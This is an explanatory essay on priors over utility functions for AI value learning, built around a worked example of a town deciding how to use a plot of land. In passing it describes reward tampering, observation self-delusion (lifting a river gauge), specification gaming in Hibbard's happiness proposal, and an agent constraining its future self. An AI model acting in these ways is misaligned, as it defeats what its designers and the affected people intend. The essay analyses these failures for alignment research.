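# Choosing a prior over utility functions: what it should contain and what should change it

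## What a prior over utility functions is and why anyone would want one

A prior over utility functions is the set of probabilities an agent gives to rival accounts of what is valuable before it has seen any evidence about which is right. Each account is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. The agent, which might be a person, a committee or a computer program, uses probabilities because it does not know which function is right, and it revises them as it learns more.

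Several fields use the idea. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier (2003) treats it as central to games with incomplete information and to software that learns a user's preferences step by step so it can make decisions for them. In philosophy, *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that a person can rationally be unsure of her own preferences, and that this uncertainty should count in her decisions just as uncertainty about the facts does. Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, applied the idea to very capable AI. How to design the pool of utility functions and their probabilities is still an open problem.

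### Utility functions

Some numerical scales record only an order, and an average taken on such a scale means nothing. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson illustrate this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and a flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps every outcome's rank but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip now looks better.

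Lotteries supply the missing information. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, her utility for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

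John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theorem on this in 1944. It assumes four things about an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
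- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, with the rest of it unchanged, never makes that lottery worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. The function is unique only up to rescaling, which means multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant. The traveller's utilities could be 0, 0.75 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5 (four times the old number, plus one), and her choices would be the same. The numbers also don't show whether one person likes something more than another person does. Two travellers can rank every lottery the same way even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. The choice of scale doesn't matter when an agent uses only one function, but when it averages over several, its decisions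 depend on how each is scaled, as Boutilier warns.

All four conditions have critics. Completeness requires an agent to compare, for instance, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that a rational person must have a view. People object to continuity on the grounds that they would never accept a risk of death for ten dollars; the usual reply is that they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The best-known objection is to independence and comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Steele and Stefánsson's version uses a lottery with a hundred tickets. One option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people choose the sure 2,400 dollars. When both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people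 switch to the 2,500-dollar gamble. Independence forbids the switch because the change was the same for both options, and no utility function over these sums of money reproduces both choices.

Given the theorem, the candidates in a pool are complete and coherent sets of preferences over risky outcomes. The theorem doesn't show which set is right. A person who chooses as Allais's subjects do won't exactly match any candidate, however large the pool.

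### Bayes' rule

Probabilities over candidates need a rule for changing them, and the standard one is Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, some 2.4 million died during that year, so the probability that a randomly chosen one died is 0.0087. Now suppose the person turns out to have been 75 or older. People of that age accounted for 57 percent of the deaths but only 6 percent of the population. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the ratio of those two percentages:

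0.00873 × 0.57 / 0.06036 = 0.082

The starting figure, 0.0087, is the prior. The 0.57 is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The result, 0.082, is the posterior. With two rival hypotheses, the rule is easiest to use in odds: the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. Evidence that is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other turns even odds into three to one.

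In a prior over utility functions, each hypothesis has the form "this candidate is the right one". The arithmetic stays the same, but the inputs are much harder to obtain. People who disagree about a prior can often agree about a likelihood, because they can count cases or design an experiment that determines it. The mortality example uses a national death count, but nobody has counted how often residents petition for a park in worlds where nature really is what matters most.

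### Dewey's value learner

Dewey starts from I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which very capable machines repeatedly improve themselves. If that happens, how well people fare will depend on the machines' goals. The obvious way to give a machine a goal is reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward along with its observations and acts to collect as much reward as it can.

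Dewey rejects this because it gives the agent the wrong goal. Designers use the reward as a stand-in for some result they want in the world, but the agent's goal is the reward itself. The agent will pursue that result only while doing so is the best way to get the reward, and a capable agent may find an easier way, such as interfering with whatever issues the reward. Dewey concludes that the goals of such agents would often conflict with people's.

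A designer could instead drop the reward and give the agent a utility function defined directly on what happens. That removes the incentive to chase a signal, but somebody then has to write the function. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the usual argument that small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, so hard thinking alone is unlikely to produce a good one. Machine learning, however, is good at finding the right hypothesis among a great many when it has suitable data. Dewey similarly proposes that the designer supply a pool of utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability given what the agent has seen and done. Dewey calls such an agent a value learner.

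In slightly lighter notation than his, the agent gives each available action *a* the value

$$V(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid d, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

and takes the action with the highest value. The symbols mean the following:

- *d* is the history so far: everything the agent has done and observed up to now.
- *h* is a complete possible history, which begins with *d* and *a* and runs on to some final moment. It includes the agent's own later actions.
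- *P(h | d, a)* is the probability that this history comes about if the agent takes action *a* now. It is an ordinary prediction about the world.
- *U* is one candidate from the pool, and *U(h)* is the number that candidate gives to the whole history.
- *P(U | h)* is the probability that *U* is the right candidate, given everything that happens in *h*.

To evaluate an action, the agent scores each future that might follow with every candidate utility function. It averages those scores, weighting each by *P(U | h)*, the probability of candidate *U* given the evidence in future *h*, and then weights the average by the probability of that future. Dewey's formula requires only that *P(U | h)* exist. The usual way to construct it is to apply Bayes' rule to a prior over the candidates and a likelihood for the evidence.

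In the formula, *P(U | h)* depends on the whole future history, not just on the past. *Value learners and wireheading*, another LessWrong post, explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone thinks the customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out which for a small penalty. If it scored its plans with today's probabilities, both destinations would look equally good whatever it found out, so finding out would not seem worth the penalty. If it instead scores each future with the probabilities it would have in that future, finding out is worth the penalty.

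The same post points out that the inner sum, over *U*, takes a history and returns a number, so it is itself a utility function. A value learner is therefore mathematically an agent with a single utility function fixed in advance, which is what Dewey wanted to avoid. But the designer's task is different, because she has to specify what would count as evidence about how much a park is worth compared with a row of houses, and doesn't have to know the answer herself.

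This may not be any easier. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objects that learning from data only moves the problem, because someone still has to specify which things in the world are the humans, what to make of people who contradict themselves, and how to infer goals from actions when many different goals fit the same actions. A mistake in any of these could do as much damage as a mistake in a utility function written by hand. The objection is a good one, and it applies to the value learner. But a designer who is unsure which of two accounts of value is right can include both in the prior and use evidence to weigh them, instead of having to pick one.

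No real machine can sum over every possible history, and *Value learners and wireheading* also finds that the design works badly with shortcuts. An agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead cares about nothing beyond that point. Its later self will look past that point and sometimes make sacrifices for things the present agent does not care about, so the present agent has a reason to stop its later self from doing so. The formula is better read as a definition of what the agent should aim for than as a program for it to run.

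### A plot of land

For example, a town asks an agent to decide how to use a plot of town-owned land. The plot can become a park, housing, or a mix of both. The agent's prior covers two candidate utility functions. Candidate A assigns utility to nature, and candidate B assigns it to homes.

| | Park | Mixed site | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (nature) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Candidate B (homes) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
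| Expected utility at even odds | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

At even odds, the mixed site has the highest average utility because it scores fairly well under both candidates, although neither ranks it first. An agent that maximized only the more probable candidate would never build it.

The result also holds for a fairly wide range of priors. If *p* is the probability of candidate A, the park is worth *p*, housing is worth 1 − *p*, and the mixed site is worth 0.6*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.1*p*. The mixed site is best as long as *p* is between 1/3 and 7/11 (about 0.64), so two designers who gave A probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 would build the same thing.

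Suppose the agent can survey the residents before it builds. The survey favours nature with probability 0.75 if A is right and 0.25 if B is right, and otherwise favours homes. Bayes' rule turns even odds into three to one for whichever candidate the survey favours. After a result for nature, the park is worth 0.75, the mixed site 0.625 and housing 0.25, so the agent builds the park. After a result for homes, it builds housing, which is also worth 0.75. The two results are equally probable beforehand, so by Dewey's formula the plan "survey, then build what it favours" is worth 0.75, against 0.65 for building the mixed site immediately. The survey is therefore worth doing if carrying it out reduces utility by less than 0.1.

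If the agent had scored the same plan with today's even odds, it would have valued the park and the housing at 0.5 each and turned down the survey.

Nearly every number in this example depends on a choice. Someone chose to include nature and homes in the pool but not, say, the interests of people who have yet to move to the town, and to give both candidates a range of 0 to 1. The even odds had no particular basis. The figures 0.75 and 0.25 depend on a view about how residents' answers relate to what is really valuable, and a sceptic could reject that view without making an arithmetic error.

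### What Dewey leaves open

Dewey's result is that a value learner can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided its designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about that function. He leaves open what that evidence is, which utility functions belong in the pool, and how probable each one is.

Experience can also correct one of the two probabilities in the formula more than the other. If the agent has a poor model of the world, its predictions fail and it can notice. It has no such check on *P(U | h)*. The agent sees survey results, petitions and finished buildings, but it never observes that candidate A was the right one, so no observation contradicts a badly built rule for interpreting the evidence. An agent with such a rule would follow it consistently towards the wrong answer, so any protection has to come from the agent's design.

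The designer of such a prior first has to decide what would make one candidate utility function right and another wrong. Then she has to choose which candidates to include, put them on a common scale so that averaging them makes sense, and set their starting probabilities. Next she has to decide what people's behaviour, words and feelings are evidence for, and whether moral intuitions and arguments also count as evidence. She also has to keep the agent from influencing the evidence it learns from, and find a way to test the prior before anyone relies on it.

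## Deciding what would make a utility function the right one

Suppose the agent deciding about the town's plot gives candidate B (homes) a probability of 0.6. A forecast that gives rain the same probability can be checked against the weather, but nothing in the example so far would settle whether B is right. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) raises the general difficulty that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to need a further standard. That standard is the target, and the designer has to choose it. She could use what people want now, what they would want after ideal reflection, or a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. She may also conclude that no fact settles the question.

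### What people want now

Considering a single resident, Ruth, avoids the problem of combining many people's wishes. If her present preferences are the target, "B has probability 0.6" means that there is a 60 percent chance that Ruth currently cares more about homes than about nature. Her choices, her statements and her brain activity could all be evidence about whether she does. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference is not enough to define human values. He proposes defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. On that definition, neuroscientists could in principle find out what Ruth values.

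Ruth can be unsure of the answer too. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* supports this by appealing to gradual change. If she drifts over ten years from preferring the park to preferring homes, there will be a period when she can't tell which she prefers, and her uncertainty then is reasonable. She can also reasonably be uncertain if a preference is just a disposition to choose, because people are often unsure how they would choose.

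The drawback of this target is that present preferences can rest on mistakes. Ruth may want the park because she wrongly thinks a rare orchid grows on the plot. Whole societies have wanted terrible things. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad conclude from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

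### What people would want after reflection

A popular repair is to say that B is right if Ruth would favour it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through calmly. The 0.6 is then a forecast of how that process would end, although nobody will ever run it. Evidence might come from how she and similar people changed their views when they learned more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies the idea to everyone at once. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned to, describes it as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. Targets of this kind allow people to be wrong about what is valuable without requiring a moral truth independent of people. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses decision theory to prove that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to gain by refining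 its values before it acts, provided that refining them doesn't use too many resources. But the proof doesn't establish which way of reflecting the designer should use, and different ways can give different answers.

More information would correct Ruth's mistake about the orchid, but it wouldn't settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. She could know everything about the plot and the housing waiting list and still have to weigh nature against homes. Suppose she would favour homes after a year with families on the list followed by a year with ecologists, but would favour nature if the order were reversed. She would learn the same facts either way, so "what Ruth would want if fully informed" has two answers.

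To get one answer, the designer has to say which procedure is ideal. She might look for one that is best whatever Ruth thinks of it. A mind that could hold all the relevant facts would be so unlike Ruth's that it is unclear why its wishes should count as hers, so even full information, which sounds neutral, is a questionable standard. Adding any further requirement, such as empathy or a taste for simple principles, is a value judgement. We can't rate the procedure by how often it gets the right answer, as we can with a method in arithmetic, because here the procedure defines the right answer. If a weekend retreat persuades nearly everyone who attends that no one should ever build on open land, we have no independent way to tell whether the guests gained an insight or lost their judgement.

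The designer could instead use the procedure that Ruth endorses. But Ruth may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the plot. The rule also exempts her opinions about reflection from the correction that her other opinions face. For example, if she would rather never hear another argument, her ideal self never hears one. Asking which procedure she would endorse after reflection is circular. Requiring that the person who comes out of a procedure approve of it doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing also meets that condition.

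Defenders can reply that most sensible procedures may reach roughly the same conclusions. Nobody knows how far this is true, but even partial agreement would be useful. If no plausible form of reflection leads Ruth to want a toxic waste dump on the plot, the designer can give almost no probability to a utility function that favors one, without choosing between procedures. The reply is much weaker for the choice between nature and homes, where reasonable people end up disagreeing.

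Ruth also risks little by deferring to reflection if she starts with no settled view. But if she starts with a firm conviction that doesn't rest on an error, reflection could lead her to give up something she cares about, even though she would have kept it had she read things in a different order.

Some critics reject or limit the target for other reasons. *Position* objects that extrapolated volition makes everything depend on what people would want, so an agent would carry out a kindly deception if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. The paper therefore proposes minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals needs and no extrapolated wish may override. These requirements would constrain the agent's actions directly rather than enter the prior as probabilities. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to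 generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help us discover. It argues that people instead have the particular morality of their own culture. If that is right, a prior over humanity's extrapolated wishes assigns probabilities to something that doesn't exist.

### A moral truth

On a realist view, B is right if homes really do matter more, whatever Ruth or anyone else would come to want. The 0.6 is then a credence, or degree of belief, in a moral claim. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who can spend 20 pounds on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact about what the money would do and still not know whether she has to give it away. That depends on how strong her obligations to distant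 strangers are, which she couldn't learn from a better survey of her own wishes.

Moral arguments and intuitions, which a later section covers, are the obvious evidence for this target. Ordinary facts could also bear on it. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. Suppose Ruth learns that she loves green, open landscapes only because her distant ancestors found food and water in them. Then her love of them is poor evidence that nature has value in itself, and a realist should lower the probability of candidate A. If the target is what Ruth wants now, the discovery changes nothing, because she loves those landscapes as much as before.

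The choice of target can therefore change how an agent uses the same evidence. In the earlier example, a survey of the residents turned even odds into three to one. That update is reasonable if the target is what residents want. If the target is a moral truth about which residents have no special insight, each survey result is equally probable whichever candidate is right, so the odds stay even.

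Now suppose the designer gives each of these two targets a probability of one half. After the survey, the favoured candidate has a probability of 0.625 instead of 0.75:

| | Park | Mixed site | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey favours nature | 0.625 | 0.6375 | 0.375 |
| Survey favours homes | 0.375 | 0.6625 | 0.625 |

The mixed site is best either way, so the survey can't change the decision. Its value falls from 0.1, when the designer was sure of the target, to zero.

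### Values that are partly undefined

In 1950, researchers asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and 36 percent said yes. They then asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, and 66 percent said yes. When they asked the questions in the opposite order, support rose to 90 percent for the American journalists and 73 percent for the communist ones. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, which reports these figures, suggests that people whose answers depended on the order had no determinate value on the matter. Most of them presumably cared somewhat about a free press and somewhat about their country, and the first question drew their attention to one of the two.

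The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has built a research programme on this idea. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, he calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and says only the last is really hard to deal with. His example is an elected leader who starts to govern in an authoritarian way. Citizens could see this as tyranny to be resisted, or as bad government to be tolerated until they can vote it out. The situation has features of both, and people who have never faced one like it don't yet have a preference about it.

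Armstrong proposes to construct a utility function for such a person from her partial preferences. These are comparisons, such as wanting a friend to come along to the cinema, that she makes inside a small mental model of a situation that leaves out nearly everything else in the world. By default, the procedure adds up her preferences about the world. Armstrong considers her preferences about what kind of person to be more fragile, so the procedure combines those in a way that none loses too much. Her preferences about her own preferences can override these defaults, within limits that make sure the procedure always reaches an answer.

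He deliberately avoids reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements until they agree. Agreement is easiest to reach with few or very simple preferences, so he expects the process to discard things people care about. He also counts it against the method if very different minds end up with similar values, since they must have lost most of what distinguished them. A moral realist would take the same convergence as a sign that they had found the truth, so this argument will persuade only people who already doubt that there is moral truth.

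If values have to be constructed, it is no longer clear what the agent is uncertain about. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. We already know everything relevant about the match and only have to decide what we mean by winning. Research on value learning usually treats a person's true reward function (the machine-learning form of a utility function) like the teapot, as something that a procedure estimates. According to the post, the procedure more often defines the function, and researchers should ask whether the definition is a good one. The post gives moral realists the same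 advice because nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true function. That extension goes too far, since people made useful measurements of temperature long before they knew what it was. But the advice fits Ruth, whose answer depends on the order of her two years.

One way to separate uncertainty from choice is to imagine that the agent knows everything about Ruth, including what she would conclude after every form of reflection. Any doubt that this knowledge removes was uncertainty, and the rest is a choice that someone still has to make. Suppose ten procedures look equally reasonable, and six would lead her to favor homes and four to favor nature. The designer can write down 0.6 for candidate B, but that is only the share of procedures that lead to homes. It would change if the designer counted the procedures differently, but not if the agent learned more about Ruth. For example, if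 the designer splits the four nature procedures into fourteen minor variants, B's share falls from 6 in 10 to 6 in 20, and the agent builds the park instead of the mixed site.

The designer may still want to use such shares as weights in a compromise, but she should keep them separate from her probabilities. If she tells the agent that surveys are evidence about them, it will spend effort investigating a question that has no answer and treat whatever it finds as a discovery.

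Armstrong accepts that someone has to choose. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* says that making human values rigorous "is not value-free". It says that whether our drunken behavior reveals our true values depends on whether we want it to, which we will probably decide when sober. In a later comment, Armstrong describes the goal as having an AI construct "reasonable extensions of human values". The target then depends on what counts as "reasonable", which different designers will understand differently.

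### Whether moral attitudes can have probabilities

Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgement is a desire, or something like one, rather than a belief. If they are right, it isn't obvious that "homes matter more" can have a probability.

The philosopher Michael Smith turned this into an argument against non-cognitivism. Moral judgements can vary independently in how sure we are of them and in how much we think is at stake. For example, someone can be certain that a small lie is a minor wrong and only half sure that eating meat is a serious one. A desire, however, seems to vary only in strength. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril give a numerical example in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*. Someone thinks eating meat has a moral value of 10 if it is permissible and −100 if it isn't, and considers the two equally likely. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. A person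 who was certain that eating meat had a value of −45 would arrive at the same figure, so we can't tell the two people apart by the strength of their desires. A value learner needs the probability and the utility as separate numbers, because it multiplies them.

MacAskill and colleagues go through the ways non-cognitivists might find room for both:

- **Desires about desires.** How much Mary wants to keep her promises would measure the importance of keeping them, and how much she wants to have that desire would measure her certainty. But a demon could threaten to harm her family unless she wanted to keep her promises. She would then badly want to have the desire, without being any surer that promises matter.
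- **An improved self.** James Lenman suggests that to wonder whether lying is wrong is to wonder whether an improved version of oneself, described in purely factual terms, would disapprove of it. This gives genuine probabilities, but it leaves no room to doubt whether what the improved self approves of is right.
- **An adviser plus a desire.** To make room for that doubt, Michael Ridge adds the strength of a person's desire to do what an ideal adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. Falling in love would then make her less certain about morality, simply because her other desires had grown. If Ridge used absolute strength instead, a depression could wipe out her moral certainty.
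- **Being for blame.** Andrew Sepielli measures certainty by how strongly a person is "for" blaming an act, and importance by how much blame she is for. But a utilitarian can be certain that murder is wrong and still oppose blaming murderers, because she thinks blame does more harm than good.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that accommodating moral uncertainty is surprisingly difficult for non-cognitivists, though perhaps not impossible. The objection is less serious for the designer of a prior than for a moral philosopher. A non-cognitivist can assign probabilities to what Ruth wants and to what an improved Ruth would approve of, because both are matters of fact. Lenman's proposal is very close to the reflection target. But a non-cognitivist can't easily give half her credence to a separate moral truth, as the designer did in the survey calculation. For her, doubt about the target itself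 is a question of which attitude to take.

### An experiment on moral confidence

Psychologists can check whether people's confidence in moral judgements behaves like probability, whatever those judgements are. Moral Bayesianism is the view that it does. Cohen and colleagues tested one part of this view, additivity. If a hot drink must be either tea or coffee, a person who is 70 percent sure it is tea should be 30 percent sure it is coffee. Desires don't have to add up this way, since someone may want both tea and coffee very much.

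The researchers gave people dilemmas with two mutually exclusive outcomes and had each person rate only one outcome per dilemma, on a slider scored from 0 to 100. They then added the average ratings for the two outcomes and measured how far the sum was from 100. In a first study, 389 people rated beliefs and desires about such things as whether they would travel to India or South America. The sums for beliefs were closer to 100 than the sums for desires, and the importance of the dilemma made no difference.

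The second study, with 355 people, added moral dilemmas, such as whether a country should admit African refugees or send them back. Separate groups rated beliefs, moral judgements and desires.

| | Average distance from 100 |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 7.04 |
| Moral judgements | 10.75 |
| Desires | 16.62 |

Moral judgements differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. A Bayesian comparison favoured the hypothesis that they resemble beliefs over the hypothesis that they resemble desires by about 9.6 to 1. However, a separate test of the resemblance to beliefs was inconclusive.

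If people want an outcome to the extent that they judge it right, their desires should become more additive when the question is a moral one. A third study tested this with 717 people, and their desires did become more additive. The average desire for an outcome also rose and fell with the average moral judgement of it.

The result is weaker than it looks because the sums add group averages, not each person's ratings. Suppose half the participants rate both outcomes at 80 and the other half rate both at 20. Each outcome then averages 50 and the sum is exactly 100, although nobody's own ratings add up to 100. The moral question also asked to what extent people deemed an action appropriate, so some may have answered how appropriate it was instead of how sure they were, and Smith's argument depends on that distinction. Even at face value, the averages for moral judgements missed a total of 100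 by almost 11 points, so a designer who took her starting probabilities from such ratings would first have to decide how to make them add up.

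## Choosing which utility functions to include

Once the designer has chosen a target, or several with a probability for each, she has to list the utility functions that might fit it. So far the pool for the town's plot has held only nature and homes. Someone who has lived by the river for years would know to add flood safety (candidate C), because the plot is on low ground and an open field soaks up floodwater that would otherwise reach the streets around it.

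| | Park | Mixed site | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (nature) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Candidate B (homes) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Candidate C (flood safety) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected utility, one third each | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Expected utility, A and B only | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

If the prior includes all three candidates, the agent builds the park. If the designer never thought of floods and so left out C, the agent builds the mixed site, which is worth only 0.1 if C is right.

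### Why a missing candidate is worse than an improbable one

A small probability on C is enough to change the decision. If the designer gives C a probability of *c* and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the park is worth 0.5 + 0.5*c* and the mixed site is worth 0.65 − 0.55*c*, so the park is the better choice when *c* is above 1/7.

Evidence can also substantially raise the probability of a candidate that starts much lower. Suppose C starts at one in a thousand and the agent then sees three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable under C as under A or B. The odds on C go from 1:999 to 1000:999, or about even. But Bayes' rule updates a candidate's prior probability by multiplying it, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero however much evidence favors it.

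A pool is misspecified if it contains neither the right utility function nor anything close to it. An agent with such a pool still divides all its probability among the candidates it has, so more evidence can make it more confident in a wrong one. Suppose residents who are worried about flooding petition the town to keep the low ground open, and the agent considers such a petition twice as likely under A, which values nature, as under B. After ten independent petitions, it gives odds of 1,024 to one in favor of A. It builds the park, which happens to be the right choice, but then refuses to let the town dig a drainage channel through the wild flowers, even though the residents were worried about flooding.

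A pool can also fail by including only extreme functions. Suppose nature and homes matter equally, so that the right function is the average of A and B, and the mixed site is best at 0.65. An agent evenly split between A and B would correctly build the mixed site today. But it believes that a survey could tell it which of the two is correct. After one survey, it has odds of three to one and builds the park or the housing, each worth 0.5. Further surveys make this worse. If each is equally likely to favour either side, one side will typically lead by about eight after a hundred surveys. The agent would then give that side's function odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to one, even though its lead is due to chance.

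The pool doesn't have to contain the exact right function. A candidate that assigned value to open ground for its views would have led to the same park as C. But two functions can match on every outcome anyone has seen and still differ on outcomes that a capable agent could bring about.

### Dimensions that no candidate mentions

An agent can cause a flood even if nobody rates floods as good. This is because a system that optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in a passage quoted in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015).

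Soares's example is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and posture, and then have a more capable system produce as much of it as possible. Soares describes the outcomes by three quantities: how many human-shaped things look happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. For nearly all of human history, these things have been people about two metres tall who matter a great deal. But the goal depends only on the count, which is highest when the things are tiny dolls that don't matter morally. Patching the goal doesn't solve this. If the designer forbids dolls, the system drugs people, and if she forbids drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

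Averaging over several candidates does not protect a dimension that they all omit. Suppose the agent also decides how much of an old drainage ditch to fill in. Each metre filled makes room for slightly more housing, which is a gain under B and makes no difference under A. The agent therefore fills in the whole ditch, however small the probability of B.

A longer list of dimensions would help, but people are bad at completing such lists. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a genetic algorithm design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the circuit board's printed tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. On a simulated board with only the features people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator. The danger of missing a dimension depends on how many options the agent has. An agent that can only pick one of three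 site plans can't push any dimension very far, so its pool of utility functions can be much cruder than that of an agent that draws up its own plans.

### Four ways of drawing up the pool

The widest pool that anyone could hope to handle contains every utility function that a computer program can calculate. It omits very little, but the designer can't list its members, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually return a number and which will run forever. It also contains far too many functions that fit the evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values apples above oranges could explain this. So could a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases, which fits perfectly but is useless for predicting what the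 person would like next. With so many functions fitting the same evidence, the designer's conclusions depend mostly on the starting probabilities. If the candidates' utilities are unbounded, the average over infinitely many of them may not exist, a problem covered in the section on putting the candidates on one scale.

A more practical pool starts from a few features and lets their weights vary:

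$$U = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

If the features are nature, homes and flood safety, this pool includes A, B, C and every compromise among them, so an agent that uses it avoids the mistake with the hundred surveys. The pool is compact, and each answer about a trade-off rules out many candidates at once. But a feature the designer forgets has a weight of zero in every candidate. The sum also fixes the rate at which one feature trades against another, so it can't represent the view that a park is only worth having if people live close enough to use it, unless the designer adds that combination as a feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many things people value are hard to write as features. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

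A short list of moral theories suits a designer who is aiming for moral truth. Philosophers have spent decades working out what the main theories imply, and people can inspect a dozen candidates by hand. But famous theories tend to be built around a single value, and if several things matter at once, a list of such theories repeats the mistake of including only extremes. Some theories also forbid kinds of action instead of scoring outcomes. And the list can contain only theories that someone has already thought of. The discussion of moral arguments covers how an agent should respond to a new one.

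The designer could instead use the preferences of actual people. A town of five thousand supplies up to five thousand candidates, and somebody near the river probably holds something like C, so the designer needn't have thought of floods herself. However, she can't ask people who have yet to move to the town, and the current residents may all share a mistake. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also warns that people adapt their preferences to what they can get, and that individual preferences can miss the standards of a group. In a hospital, nurses may emphasise care of the whole patient and doctors accurate diagnosis, while both professions follow shared principles such as respect for the patient's autonomy. Adding up everyone's preferences may blur the difference between the two roles.

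The designer can combine these methods. For the plot, the designer could take the features from residents' I-know-it-when-I-see-it lists and a few moral theories, let the weights vary freely, and give a small share of the probability to a much wider class of utility functions. That class would rarely affect a decision, but including it would give more candidates a nonzero probability.

### What the functions take as input

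Choosing what the utility functions take as input excludes some candidates before the designer assigns any probabilities.

A utility function can be defined over the agent's observations. Candidate C, for example, could score the readings of a gauge in the river. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that the set of possible observations stays the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. But an agent that wants low readings can get them by lifting the gauge out of the water. To prevent such self-delusion, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) applies the utility function to the agent's learned model of its environment. The designer, knowing that the world contains a river and houses, writes specifications that identify them in the model and assigns utilities to their states. Lifting the gauge then changes the reading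 but not the agent's estimate of the water level, because the agent knows that it moved the gauge.

People also care about things they will never observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth gives the example of wanting people he will never meet to be happy. His choices don't affect them, so his behaviour can't reveal the wish, and a utility function defined over his observations can't express it. The complete physical state of the universe doesn't seem to be the right input either, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. They value things in their own picture of the world, and some of these, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not exist. An agent that adopts a person's picture also adopts her errors, while an agent with a more accurate picture may find nothing in it that matches what she values.

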